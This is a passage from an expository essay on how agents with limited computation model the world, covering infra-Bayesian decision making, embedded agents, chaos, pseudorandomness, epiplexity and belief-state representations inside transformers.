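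Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every way in which Omega might choose. Whatever answers she gives, Omega could choose in a way that makes her lose on average, so she refuses to bet. A Bayesian who suspected Omega of choosing against him could refuse too, but he would need a hypothesis about how Omega chooses. Ingrid can leave that open, which matters if Omega is too complex to model.

This caution can make an agent refuse favorable bets. Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent believes only that a coin's chance of heads is somewhere between 40% and 60%. It avoids the false certainty of the Bayesian in the earlier example. But if someone offers it a bet on heads on the same terms, it calculates a worst case of 0.4 × 1.10 − 0.6 × 1, a loss of 16 cents, and refuses. If the coin is fair, the agent has turned down an average gain of 5 cents. The agent assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses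 leave open. It can have a prior over many such sets and learn, for instance, that meteor strikes are rare, so it does not have to guard against every conceivable disaster.

The known guarantees are also measured against a worst case. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proves limits on the losses of an agent that repeatedly chooses among options whose results it can only partly predict. Losses are measured against what the best choice would earn against an adversary, so the agent can meet this standard and still earn much less than the actual world allows. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that it is easier to compete with a worst-case value than with the best hypothesis in hindsight.

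Updating also becomes more complicated. In an example from Kosoy and Appel, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In world 1, it gets 1 point for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In world 2, it gets half a point whenever the coin lands tails, and if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 point for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent does not know which world it is in. Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails can do no harm, which leaves two plans:

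| Plan | Average in world 1 | Average in world 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Always saying "tails" is the better plan. But once the coin has landed heads, each answer earns 1 point in one world and 0 in the other, so both have a worst case of 0 and the agent has no reason to keep to its plan. To stay consistent, it has to remember how much it would have earned in each world if the coin had landed tails. An infra-Bayesian agent must store such a number for each distribution it considers, along with the usual probabilities.

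A reader of Gelb's essay questioned whether learning requires hypotheses that the agent can compute. Suppose a black box reports either the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to each other, or the size of the largest group with no links at all. Both are NP-hard to compute, but a learner can find out which one the box reports by asking about a network of 50 points that are all linked. The answer is 50 in the first case and 1 in the second. Someone replying in the same discussion granted the point but considered such cases contrived, and argued that it is very implausible that anyone could write down a set of hypotheses that an agent could feasibly learn from and that contained an exact description of the universe. Even in the reader's example, the learner knows which function is right but cannot predict its values for large networks.

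### Agents that include themselves in their hypotheses

The opposite approach is to restore realizability. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself, so the agent predicts its own actions along with its observations. The agent needs a grain of truth, meaning that its prior must give the actual universe a probability above zero. Its predictions then converge to the true probabilities, even in a world that keeps changing because other agents are learning too.

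An embedded Bayesian agent can treat its own choices as evidence about what others will choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When the agent plays against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates.

The grain of truth is hard to obtain. If the hypotheses are all the computable universes, an agent that averages over them is uncomputable, so none of those universes contains it. The paper solves this problem with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about the behavior of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction of the contrary agent by answering some questions at random. It tells that agent "red" half of the time and "blue" the other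 half, so the agent presses each button half of the time, as the oracle's probabilities imply. The result shows that exact mutual prediction is logically consistent, but it doesn't give a bounded agent a way to achieve it, because no computer can act as a reflective oracle.

### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed in 2024 that learning systems should assume a world much bigger than themselves. Under this big world hypothesis, an agent may lack the capacity to represent the best fixed policy, so it should keep adjusting an approximate one to suit its present situation. The sequence of doubling runs, in which each run of identical flips is twice as long as the last, shows why this can work. An agent that expects the last outcome to repeat is wrong once per run, or about 20 times in the first million flips, while the agent that bets on the more common outcome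 so far is wrong about 350,000 times.

Researchers usually study agents that are smaller than their world by imposing a limit on the agent, such as a small memory. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead derive the limit from the agent being part of its world. They use a universal-local environment, in which any algorithm can run and every part changes by the same rule, which depends only on nearby parts. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends on its own color and those of its eight neighbors.

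An agent in such a world is a finite group of cells. Some receive input, some produce output, and the rest store the agent's internal state. Everything else is the agent's environment, which it can observe only in part. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the number of internal cells limits what any such agent can do, and that there are always sequences of inputs and outputs it cannot produce. For instance, an agent with 10 two-colored internal cells has 1,024 internal states, so if its input never changes, it must start to repeat itself within 1,024 steps. The result covers agents of every size but does not establish how much the limit hinders them. An agent with 332 such cells might not repeat itself for about 10^100 steps.

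They also propose a goal for such agents, called interactivity. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behavior, minus the length of the shortest program that does so when given the agent's past behavior. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero because its behavior is simple, and so does one that acts at random, because its past doesn't help predict its future. An agent that replays 1,000 random bits it recorded earlier scores about 1,000, but it needs about 1,000 bits of memory to store them. In general, an agent's capacity limits the interactivity it can achieve.

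No program can compute interactivity exactly, so Lewandowski and colleagues approximate it with two predictors of the agent's behavior, one that keeps learning and one that is frozen. The agent's score is the frozen predictor's error minus the learning predictor's error. They prove that an agent with this goal does worse if it stops learning. This follows almost directly from the definition, since a predictor that has stopped learning makes the same errors as its frozen copy. The result does not imply that an agent with an ordinary goal, such as keeping a room warm, would always benefit from learning more.

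In their experiment, an agent observed only its own actions and tried to keep its interactivity high. Its policy was a deep neural network that was either linear or used ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Stacking linear layers adds nothing to what a network can represent, while ReLU units let it represent far more. Even so, the linear network sustained its interactivity by producing waves that slowly changed shape, while the ReLU network's interactivity collapsed as its actions lost any predictable pattern. Making the linear network deeper raised its interactivity a great deal, while making it wider helped only slightly.

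Lewandowski and colleagues connect the collapse to loss of plasticity, in which a network that trains for a long time becomes worse at learning new things. If they are right, an agent that can represent a complicated world may still fail to keep up with it. However, they used a single artificial task, and the predictor was linear in every run, which may have favored linear policies.

### Chaos

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future and past. *To MIRI-style folk, you can’t simulate the universe from the beginning*, an online essay, argues that no such being could fit inside the universe it was simulating. A commenter replied that an agent in the Game of Life could later rerun its own past exactly if it had enough room. It would also have to know the exact starting state, and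 in a chaotic world even a tiny error in that state soon ruins the result. Chaos would therefore be a separate reason to use coarse models, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) considers a ball that bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the others. Two balls on slightly different paths hit a disk at points where its surface faces in slightly different directions. The bounce doubles this difference in angle, and the paths spread apart on the way to the next disk. With these measurements, the gap between the balls grows at least fivefold per bounce. After 12 bounces, a gap the size of an atom, 10^-10 meters, has grown by a factor of at least 5^12, to at least 2.4 cm, so one ball may hit the middle of a disk that the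 other misses.

Nobody can place or measure a ball more precisely than that, so no agent can predict its path for more than about 12 bounces. Making the first measurement a thousand times more precise would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) apply the same reasoning to the weather in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. They report that detailed simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about 10 days. A coarse model based on these averages can therefore still predict a good deal after a detailed one has failed. In some chaotic systems, though, the averages also change unpredictably.

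Critics of the pinball argument replied that controlling something does not require predicting it far ahead. A player who could nudge the ball after every bounce, correcting its position to within a millimeter, would need an accurate model of only one bounce rather than twelve. The error would grow to about 5 mm by the next bounce, but the player could correct it again and keep the ball between the disks indefinitely.

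Feedback works only if the agent can observe and act before errors grow too large. Nobody can touch the ball between bounces in Heninger's idealized pinball game or make small corrections throughout the atmosphere. But agents can often choose situations in which feedback works. Heninger notes that professional pinball players avoid the parts of the table where the ball's motion is chaotic. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that score well and return it to them.

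## What an observer with limited computation can learn from data

Pinball is unpredictable because nobody can measure the ball precisely enough, and a faster computer would not help. Other data are unpredictable only because the observer cannot do enough computing. A pseudorandom generator, for example, is a short program that stretches a random string of bits, the seed, into a much longer string. One common design encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key, and joins the results. It can produce a million bits from a 256-bit seed in a fraction of a second, and anyone with the seed can reproduce them. The output should look like a million coin flips to an observer who has the program but not the seed.

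The observer could try every seed until one reproduces the output. There are about 10^77 seeds of 256 bits, so an agent with 10^100 operations might be able to do this, but not if the seeds were somewhat longer. A generator is secure if no polynomial-time method can tell its output from real coin flips noticeably better than by guessing. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator is secure exactly when no such method can predict its next bit noticeably better than chance.

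Secure pseudorandom generators can therefore replace real randomness in almost any fast program. For example, the sorting program quicksort can make its choices at random. If it ran noticeably slower with pseudorandom choices, an observer could use its running time to distinguish them from random ones, so the generator would not be secure.

Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. They exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since reversing it means factoring the product. If P equals NP, there are no one-way functions, because a program could quickly find an input that leads to any given output. A proof that P differs from NP would not be enough to show that one-way functions exist, since it would show only that some instances are hard, and a one-way function has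 to be hard to reverse almost every time.

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, linked one-way functions to data compression. They considered the task of finding, for a random string of n bits, the length of the shortest program that prints it within a polynomial time limit. They proved that one-way functions exist if and only if every fast method for this task fails on at least a small share of strings, 1/p(n) for some fixed polynomial p. If fast observers could almost always tell how far a string can be compressed, secure pseudorandomness would be impossible.

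### Information that an observer can use

Shannon's information theory, from 1948, does not account for how much computation a task requires. It assigns a code of log₂(1/p) bits to an outcome with probability p, so likely outcomes get short codes, and the average code length is the entropy of the data. A million bits computed from a 256-bit seed have an entropy of at most 256 bits, because there are only 2^256 possible seeds. Likewise, an intercepted message encrypted with RSA contains all the information in the original, because only one original fits it, even if the eavesdropper could never work it out.

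*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a measure that depends on the observer, called V-information. V is the family of predictors that the observer can use. H_V(Y) is the average code length for Y under the best predictor in V that sees no data, and H_V(Y | X) is the average under the best one that sees X. The difference is the usable information that X gives about Y:

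I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The rule about matching coins, which no tree of variables could capture, shows how computation can increase the information an observer can use. Let X be the results of the two tosses and let Y record whether they match. If the observer's predictors can only add up separate evidence from each coin, X gives the observer 0 bits of usable information about Y. If someone first computes whether the coins match and includes the answer in X, the usable information rises to 1 bit.

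In Shannon's theory, processing data can never increase the information the data carries about something else. Processing can increase V-information, as decrypting a message does. X may also give an observer more V-information about Y than Y gives about X, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out.

Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, explain that a simulation of particle collisions can turn structure that is only implicit in a theory into a form physicists can use. But computation cannot recover information that a detector failed to record.

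### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) see two gaps in V-information. It limits which predictors an observer can use, but not how much computation the observer can use to find a good one. It also measures only how unpredictable the data remain, not how much the observer had to learn.

Their alternative starts from a time limit, T. A program P qualifies if, within T steps, it can give the probability of any possible dataset and can also generate datasets with those probabilities. A program may train a predictor as part of its run, in which case the training counts towards the limit. Of all the programs that qualify, P* is the one that minimizes

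|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average code length of the data X when P supplies the probabilities. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, which measures how much structure an observer with this time limit can extract. The second term evaluated at P* is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much remains unpredictable to that observer.

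Suppose, with invented numbers, that the data are a million bits long and there are four programs to choose from:

| Program | Its length | Code length of the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: treats all strings as equally likely | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| B: uses a few common patterns | 5,000 | 700,000 | 705,000 |
| C: uses many rarer patterns as well | 150,000 | 600,000 | 750,000 |
| D: simulates the source, slowly | 2,000 | 100,000 | 102,000 |

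If D exceeds the time limit, B has the lowest total, so the epiplexity is 5,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 700,000 bits. For an observer with enough time for D, these values are 2,000 and 100,000 bits. Epiplexity also depends on the amount of data. With ten times as much data of the same kind, and still not enough time for D, C would have the lowest total, at 6,150,000 bits compared with 7,005,000 for B, and the epiplexity would rise to 150,000 bits.

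For real coin flips, no program beats A, so the data have a great deal of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom data look the same to an observer with any polynomial time limit. If the output is n bits long and no fast test can tell it from coin flips with an advantage of more than ε, then

H_T ≥ n − 2 − nε and S_T ≤ c + nε

where H_T is the time-bounded entropy, S_T is the epiplexity and c is a constant. If nε is negligible, a million pseudorandom bits have at least 999,998 bits of time-bounded entropy. The observer's program may contain the generator, but this does not help, because the seed is random and the program has to cover every seed.

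The proof turns any successful predictor P into a test. The observer checks whether P gives a string at least 2^t times its probability under coin flips, which would shorten the string's code by at least t bits. Probabilities sum to 1, so at most 2^(n−t) strings can pass, and a string of coin flips passes with a chance of at most 2^−t. Pseudorandom output passes with a chance of at most 2^−t + ε, since otherwise the test would distinguish it from coin flips. Adding up these chances for every t from 1 to n, and allowing one bit for rounding, shows that P saves at most 2 + nε bits on average. Program A achieves a total of n + c, and the total for P* is no larger, so P* is at most c + 2 + nε bits long.

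The theoretical results are much weaker for data with a lot of structure. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that some data have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n. For a million bits, log₂ n is only about 20. The evidence that limited observers can find far more structure than this comes from experiments.

### How to estimate epiplexity

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks instead. Before each training step, they record the code length of the new examples under the network's current predictions, and subtract their code length under the finished network. The sum of these differences is a rough estimate of epiplexity. On a graph of prediction error during training, this sum is the area between the curve and its final level. The area is small for random data, where the error never falls, and for very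 simple data, where it falls at once. It is large when the network keeps improving for a long time.

A more rigorous method trains a second network, the student, on examples that the first network generates. The estimate is the number of bits needed to send those examples to someone who has an up-to-date copy of the student. That person could rebuild the finished student from the message, so the method gives an actual code for the student. This method takes two to ten times as long as the less rigorous one, and its estimates are typically several times lower. The two methods rank datasets similarly, so comparisons between datasets are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

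### Three simple rules

Finzi and colleagues tested these ideas on elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black and white cells in which a cell's next color depends on its own color and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can be colored in eight ways, and a rule sets the next color for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules.

The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to take a row of 64 cells and predict the row that results from applying one of three rules 48 times.

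| Rule | A cell's next color | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | the opposite of its left neighbor's | low | low |
| 30 | black if the left neighbor is black or at least one of the other two cells is, but not both | high | low |
| 54 | flips if at least one neighbor is black | medium | high |

Rule 15 shifts the row one place to the right at each step and reverses the colors. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, leaving the starting row shifted by 48 places, and the networks soon predicted it almost perfectly. With rule 30 they made no progress, just as if the final rows had been random. With rule 54 they improved slowly and kept improving with more computation. The three rules are equally short and take equally long to run, so neither a rule's length nor its running time determines how much a network can learn from its results.

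A shortage of operations does not explain these differences. Applying a rule 48 times to 64 cells takes 3,072 cell updates, and even the smallest network did more arithmetic than that on each row, so a short ordinary program could predict all three rules perfectly in the same time. If the definition's search really covered every program, all three datasets would have low epiplexity and almost no time-bounded entropy.

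The networks were also limited to nine layers for carrying out 48 steps that depend on each other, and they had to find a method through training. Finzi and colleagues note that the definition can be restricted to models that a given training procedure can reach. The measurements describe observers with these limits, and would be different for an observer that could write and run its own programs.

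### Learning more than the source contains

A predictor sometimes needs abilities that the process behind the data does not have. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and write the clues to fit, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to work it out from the clues.

In an experiment with the same structure, Finzi and colleagues applied rule 30 four times to random rows of 32 cells. They hid the first h cells of the starting row, with h from 0 to 5, and trained networks to predict the final row one cell at a time. A network could do this by running the rule on all 2^h possible versions of the hidden part and dropping each version that didn't match the cells revealed so far. The networks eventually reached the lowest possible average code length, h bits per row. The computation they needed grew exponentially with h, as this method would require. The estimated epiplexity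 also rose with h, even though the program that made the data only ran the rule forwards and removed cells.

Five hidden cells leave just 32 possibilities to check. With several hundred, an observer would have to find a shortcut or accept worse predictions.

The data in a second experiment were sequences of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight, in which each symbol's probability depended only on the symbol before it. The networks were given the table of these probabilities with some parts missing, and could estimate the missing parts efficiently by counting what had followed each symbol so far. The estimated epiplexity was highest when only part of the table was missing, because the networks then had to learn both to read the table and to count.

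The order of the data can have a similar effect. It is easy to work out the final position of a chess game from its moves, but much harder to work out plausible moves from the final position. Networks given the final position before the moves made worse predictions overall than networks given the moves first, but had a higher estimated epiplexity. After further training on two new tasks, they did about as well as the other networks at chess puzzles and better at judging which side was ahead. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee an advantage on any particular task, because the structure a network learns may be irrelevant to that task.

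### Less computation can require a larger model

Rule 54 produces patterns that move along the row at a steady speed and change in regular ways when they collide. An observer can predict the row approximately by learning these patterns, without calculating every step.

To test whether this depends on computing power, Finzi and colleagues applied rule 54 for 64 steps and compared two kinds of network. One predicted the final row directly. The other wrote out the row after every four steps, so it predicted only four steps ahead each time. Writing out the intermediate rows took extra computation and added to the code length.

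At small compute budgets, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose with the budget. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better. The total code length then fell sharply, and so did the epiplexity, because simulating the process requires little more than the rule. Networks that used 2, 4 or 8 stages instead of 16 had no advantage over the direct ones.

Finzi and colleagues conclude that networks below the threshold learn the moving patterns and their collisions, while those above it learn the rule. This interpretation is plausible, but the experiment measured how much the networks learned and did not identify the patterns in their weights. The interpretation also fits how enthusiasts of the Game of Life predict what will happen, using named moving and stable patterns such as gliders and blocks. A computer with no limit on its running time can make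 the same predictions from the rules alone.

An observer with less computation may need a larger and richer model. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program could play perfectly given enough time. But the networks of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, have tens of millions of parameters.

For natural data and realistic amounts of computing power, Finzi and colleagues expect more computation to reveal more structure. They describe the rule 54 result, in which the best model shrank as computing power grew, as uncommon, because the exact simulation was within reach. A simple program might be able to reproduce natural data by simulating the laws of physics, but they think the computation is probably out of reach for any observer that could physically exist. By Lloyd's estimate, the universe may have performed up to 10^120 operations so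 far, so an agent limited to 10^100 could not replay them all.

In Finzi and colleagues' measurements on natural data, text had higher epiplexity than chess games, and small images had the lowest. Over 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail. Finzi and colleagues also derive a formula for the epiplexity of a very large dataset from the rate at which networks improve with more data. With published constants for text, it gives about 9 × 10^10 bits of structure for a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 11 gigabytes, and about 2.7 × 10^12 bits of unpredictable content. The formula uses the cruder estimation method, which tends to give high values. It also assumes that networks improve smoothly, so it could not reveal a threshold like the one for rule 54.

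### Stored work and fresh work

Sunehag compares observers by the work they need to produce a result. The computational depth of a result is the least work needed to produce it from a description close to the shortest possible. A long string of coin flips is shallow, because its shortest description is roughly the string itself and a program only has to print it. Pseudorandom output is shallow too, because the generator produces it quickly from the seed. A table of results for chess endgames is deep, because working it out from the rules takes a lot of computation.

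Extra information can replace some of the work. Suppose an agent is looking for the one string of n bits that a checking program accepts, and tries candidates one at a time. Each bit that somebody reveals halves the number of candidates. If the string has 400 bits, an agent that can make 10^100 tests needs a hint of 68 bits. An agent with a smaller budget needs a longer hint, and in Sunehag's view this may be part of why the results of simple rules can seem complex to people. (A better method than trying every candidate might need less help.)

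The information can also come from the agent's own earlier work. Sunehag defines work-reducing information as stored information that lowers the minimum work a task needs when everything else stays the same. To measure what an endgame table contributes, one would run the same chess program on the same position with and without the table, and require equally good moves. If the program needed ten million steps without the table and a thousand with it, the table would save 9,999,000 steps.

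Building the table also takes computation. If it took 10^15 steps, the table would save that many steps after about 100 million such positions. This is a form of amortised computation, in which an agent does work once and reuses the result instead of calculating it again.

Stored work can take up little space. In rule 102, another elementary cellular automaton, a cell's next color is black if exactly one of the cell and its right neighbor is black. After two steps, the neighbor has entered the calculation twice and cancels out, so the result depends only on the cell itself and the cell two places to its right. The same cancellation happens whenever the number of steps is a power of two. After 1,024 steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the cell itself and the cell 1,024 places to its right was black at the start. Checking those two starting cells replaces the 524,800 updates needed to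 calculate the result step by step.

An observer with little time therefore does not always need a larger model, since a short program may contain the right shortcut. But discovering the shortcut and showing that it works may take far more effort than using it.

Sunehag uses the term grasp for the performance a system can reach at each work budget, with a fixed amount of outside information. Suppose two versions of a language model can check their answers, and one solves a problem in 10% of attempts while the other solves it in 40%. To solve it with at least 90% reliability, the first needs 22 attempts and the second needs 5. The second has the better grasp of the problem, while the first can succeed only by what Sunehag calls grind.

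By this standard, whether a system knows something depends on how much computation it can do. A program that contains only the rules of chess knows the result of every endgame if it has unlimited time, but very few if it has one second. Which of two systems has the better grasp of a subject can also depend on how much time they have. A chess program with a large endgame table and a weak search might play an endgame better than a program with a smaller table and a stronger search when each has a second per move, but worse when each has an hour.

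## Approximate models inside trained networks

Trained networks are observers with a fixed limit on computation, and researchers can look inside them to see what they represent. For each symbol it reads, a transformer passes its intermediate results from layer to layer in a list of numbers called the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, each list has 1,600 numbers. Researchers can record these numbers, known as activations, and compare them with what an ideal predictor would need to track.

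### What a predictor has to keep track of

The comparison is easiest for data from a hidden Markov process, which has a hidden state and emits a symbol at each step. The state changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. One simple example emits 0, then 1, then the result of a coin flip, and repeats. Its hidden state is its position in this cycle. An observer who joins partway through must infer the position from the digits alone.

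The observer's belief state is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. When a symbol x arrives, Bayes's rule turns the old belief state η into a new one, η′:

η′ = η T(x) / P(x)

T(x) is a table of the chances of moving from each state to each other state while printing x, and P(x) is the total chance of seeing x. For the three-step cycle, the rule gives these belief states:

| Digits seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Coin flip is next | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
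|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in every row, but the probabilities of later digits differ between rows. After 01, the digit after next is certain to be 0. After 10, it is certain to be 1 if the next digit is 0. A belief state therefore contains more than a prediction of the next symbol. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state more generally, as any summary of the past that predicts the whole future as well as the past itself does. This definition also works for ordinary text, where nobody knows the hidden states.

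### Belief states in transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next symbol of such processes, then looked for belief states in their activations. One of the processes, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state. The belief states of an ideal observer form a fractal in this triangle. The researchers knew the correct belief state for every sequence of symbols, and used linear regression to look for weighted sums of the network's 64 activations that reproduced it. The regression recovered the fractal, which became sharper during training.

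A regression on many activations can find patterns that aren't there, so the researchers checked for this in two ways. A regression fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%, and regression found no pattern when they shuffled the belief states among the sequences.

A transformer can look back at the whole sequence at every step, so it doesn't need to store distinctions that make no difference to the next symbol. To test whether it stores them anyway, Shai and colleagues used a process that generates two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. An ideal observer of this process passes through 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances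 between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The full set of distinctions appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all layers. The last layer had lost many of them, which makes sense because it is used only to predict the next bit.

### How attention approximates Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule updates a belief state one symbol at a time, starting each update from the result of the previous one. A transformer cannot compute belief states this way because it processes all the symbols in parallel, and only its attention layers move information between positions. An attention layer adds up contributions from the current and earlier positions, each multiplied by a nonnegative weight.

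*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) works out what kind of updating this allows. Mess3 has three hidden states, A, B and C. In one of the paper's settings, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 at each step and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then prints a letter, which matches the new state 60% of the time and is each of the other two letters 20% of the time.

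An observer starts with a belief of 33.3% in each state. If the first letter is an a, the belief in A rises to 60%. The process may then change state, which lowers the belief to 0.7 × 60% + 0.15 × 40% = 48%. The excess over 33.3% has shrunk from 26.7 to 14.7 percentage points, a factor of 0.55, and it would shrink by the same factor at each further step without a new letter. If the second letter is also an a, Bayes's rule multiplies the 48% by 0.6 and the 26% for each of B and C by 0.2. After rescaling, the belief in A is 73%.

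An attention layer can compute a simpler formula:

belief = starting belief + Σ (belief given only one of the letters − starting belief)

The formula treats each letter as if it were the only evidence, works out how much that letter alone would change the belief, and adds up the changes. For two a's, the recent one adds 26.7 points and the older one 14.7, so the belief in A is 33.3 + 26.7 + 14.7, or about 75%. The two methods compare as follows (rounded figures for A, B and C):

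| Letters seen | Bayes's rule | Sum of separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| a | 60%, 20%, 20% | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| a, a | 73%, 13%, 13% | 75%, 13%, 13% |
| a, b | 32%, 51%, 17% | 35%, 53%, 13% |
| a long run of a's | 82%, 9%, 9% | 93%, 4%, 4% |

The sum overshoots when letters repeat, because each new *a* partly duplicates the information in the earlier ones. If letters matched the state 70% of the time instead of 60%, a long run of *a*'s would push the sum to 115%, which is impossible for a probability.

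Piotrowski and colleagues used the formula to predict the shape of a one-layer network's activations after attention. The prediction fit the trained networks closely when letters matched the state between 20% and 60% of the time, and less closely outside that range. In the setting above, the attention weights fell by a factor of about 0.55 with each step back, almost regardless of the letters. Each letter's contribution pointed towards one corner of the triangle. The next part of the network, which works on each position separately, bent the distorted shape into nearly correct belief states. The researchers did not fully work out how it does this.

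The formula also predicts when a network needs more than one attention head (set of attention weights). Suppose the process moves to each other state with probability 0.4 and stays in the same state only 20% of the time. Having been in A one step ago is then evidence against being in A now, and the effect of a letter changes sign with every step back. Because attention weights cannot be negative, a network with a single head predicted worse on processes like this. Networks with two heads used one for letters an even number of steps back and the other, with the opposite effect, for letters an odd number of steps back.

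### Tracking parts separately

Mess3 is small, but belief states grow quickly when a process has several parts. Five parts with three states each have 3^5 = 243 joint states, so a belief state needs 242 numbers (the probabilities sum to 1, which fixes the last one). If the parts remain independent given what the observer has seen, the observer can track each part separately with two numbers, or 10 in all.

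Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on data from five parts of this size. They merged the parts' outputs into one of 432 symbols, so nothing about a symbol showed that it had parts. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, whereas tracking the parts jointly would have needed 135. A larger network with 480 numbers in its residual stream had plenty of room for joint tracking, but it too tracked the parts separately.

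The researchers then replaced some of the symbols with random ones. An observer can't tell which symbols are genuine, and each symbol is informative about either all five parts or none, so beliefs about different parts become linked. Tracking the parts separately ignores these links, so it predicts less well. Even so, at every noise level the networks first settled on about 10 dimensions, within hundreds of training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they gradually added dimensions and their predictions improved. Early in training, the networks made the same kind of approximation as Chow and Liu's trees, which save space by leaving out some of the relations between variables.

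*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to parts that influence each other. In one experiment, simulated agents passed messages around a circle, as in the game of telephone. Tracking N agents jointly takes up to 9^N − 1 numbers, while tracking them separately takes 8N. For five agents, that is up to 59,048 numbers versus 40. The networks again tracked the agents separately.

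A regression can show that information is present in a network but not that the network uses it. Ehrlich and colleagues therefore edited the activations in a network trained on two interacting agents, replacing the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied, so it was using these representations. The same kind of edit worked less well for some other processes.

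They also hid one agent's actions, half of the data, from the observer. An ideal observer needed 8 dimensions with the full data and about 22 with those actions hidden. The trained networks' average rose from 16 to 27. Seeing both agents' actions had kept the observer's beliefs about the two agents separate, so an observer who sees less may need a larger model.

Separate representations do not prove that the data came from separate agents. Ehrlich and colleagues show that any process with two streams of data can be described as two agents responding to each other, and a process may have several such descriptions. All of these networks were small and trained on artificial data, so it is unknown whether language models trained on ordinary text form separate representations in this way.

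### More features than dimensions

A network may need to represent more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being about dogs or being in French. Superposition is the idea that a network can fit in extra features by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studied this in small artificial networks and found cases in which two dimensions held five features.

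The five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the activations point in its direction. If only one feature is active, at strength 1, its reading is 1, its two neighbors' readings are cos 72° = 0.31, and the other two readings are cos 144° = −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only the active feature with a nonzero reading.

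This fails when two features that aren't neighbors are active together. Each has a value of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the inactive feature between them has a value of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The subtraction removes both active features and leaves only the inactive one between them. In the example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a network given "dog" and "heart" at once might register "apple" instead.

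Superposition therefore works best for features that are rarely active together. If each of the five features is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then when one is active, the chance that at least one other is also active is only about 4%.

Superposition may help explain scaling laws, the regular way language models' errors fall as the models grow. Random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width of a network halves the interference. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore found in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) that the error of a toy model with heavy superposition falls roughly as 1/m for many mixes of common and rare features. Several families of open language models follow about the same rule. But other proposed explanations also predict that errors fall as a power of model size, so this match does not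 establish the cause.

### The dispute over single neurons

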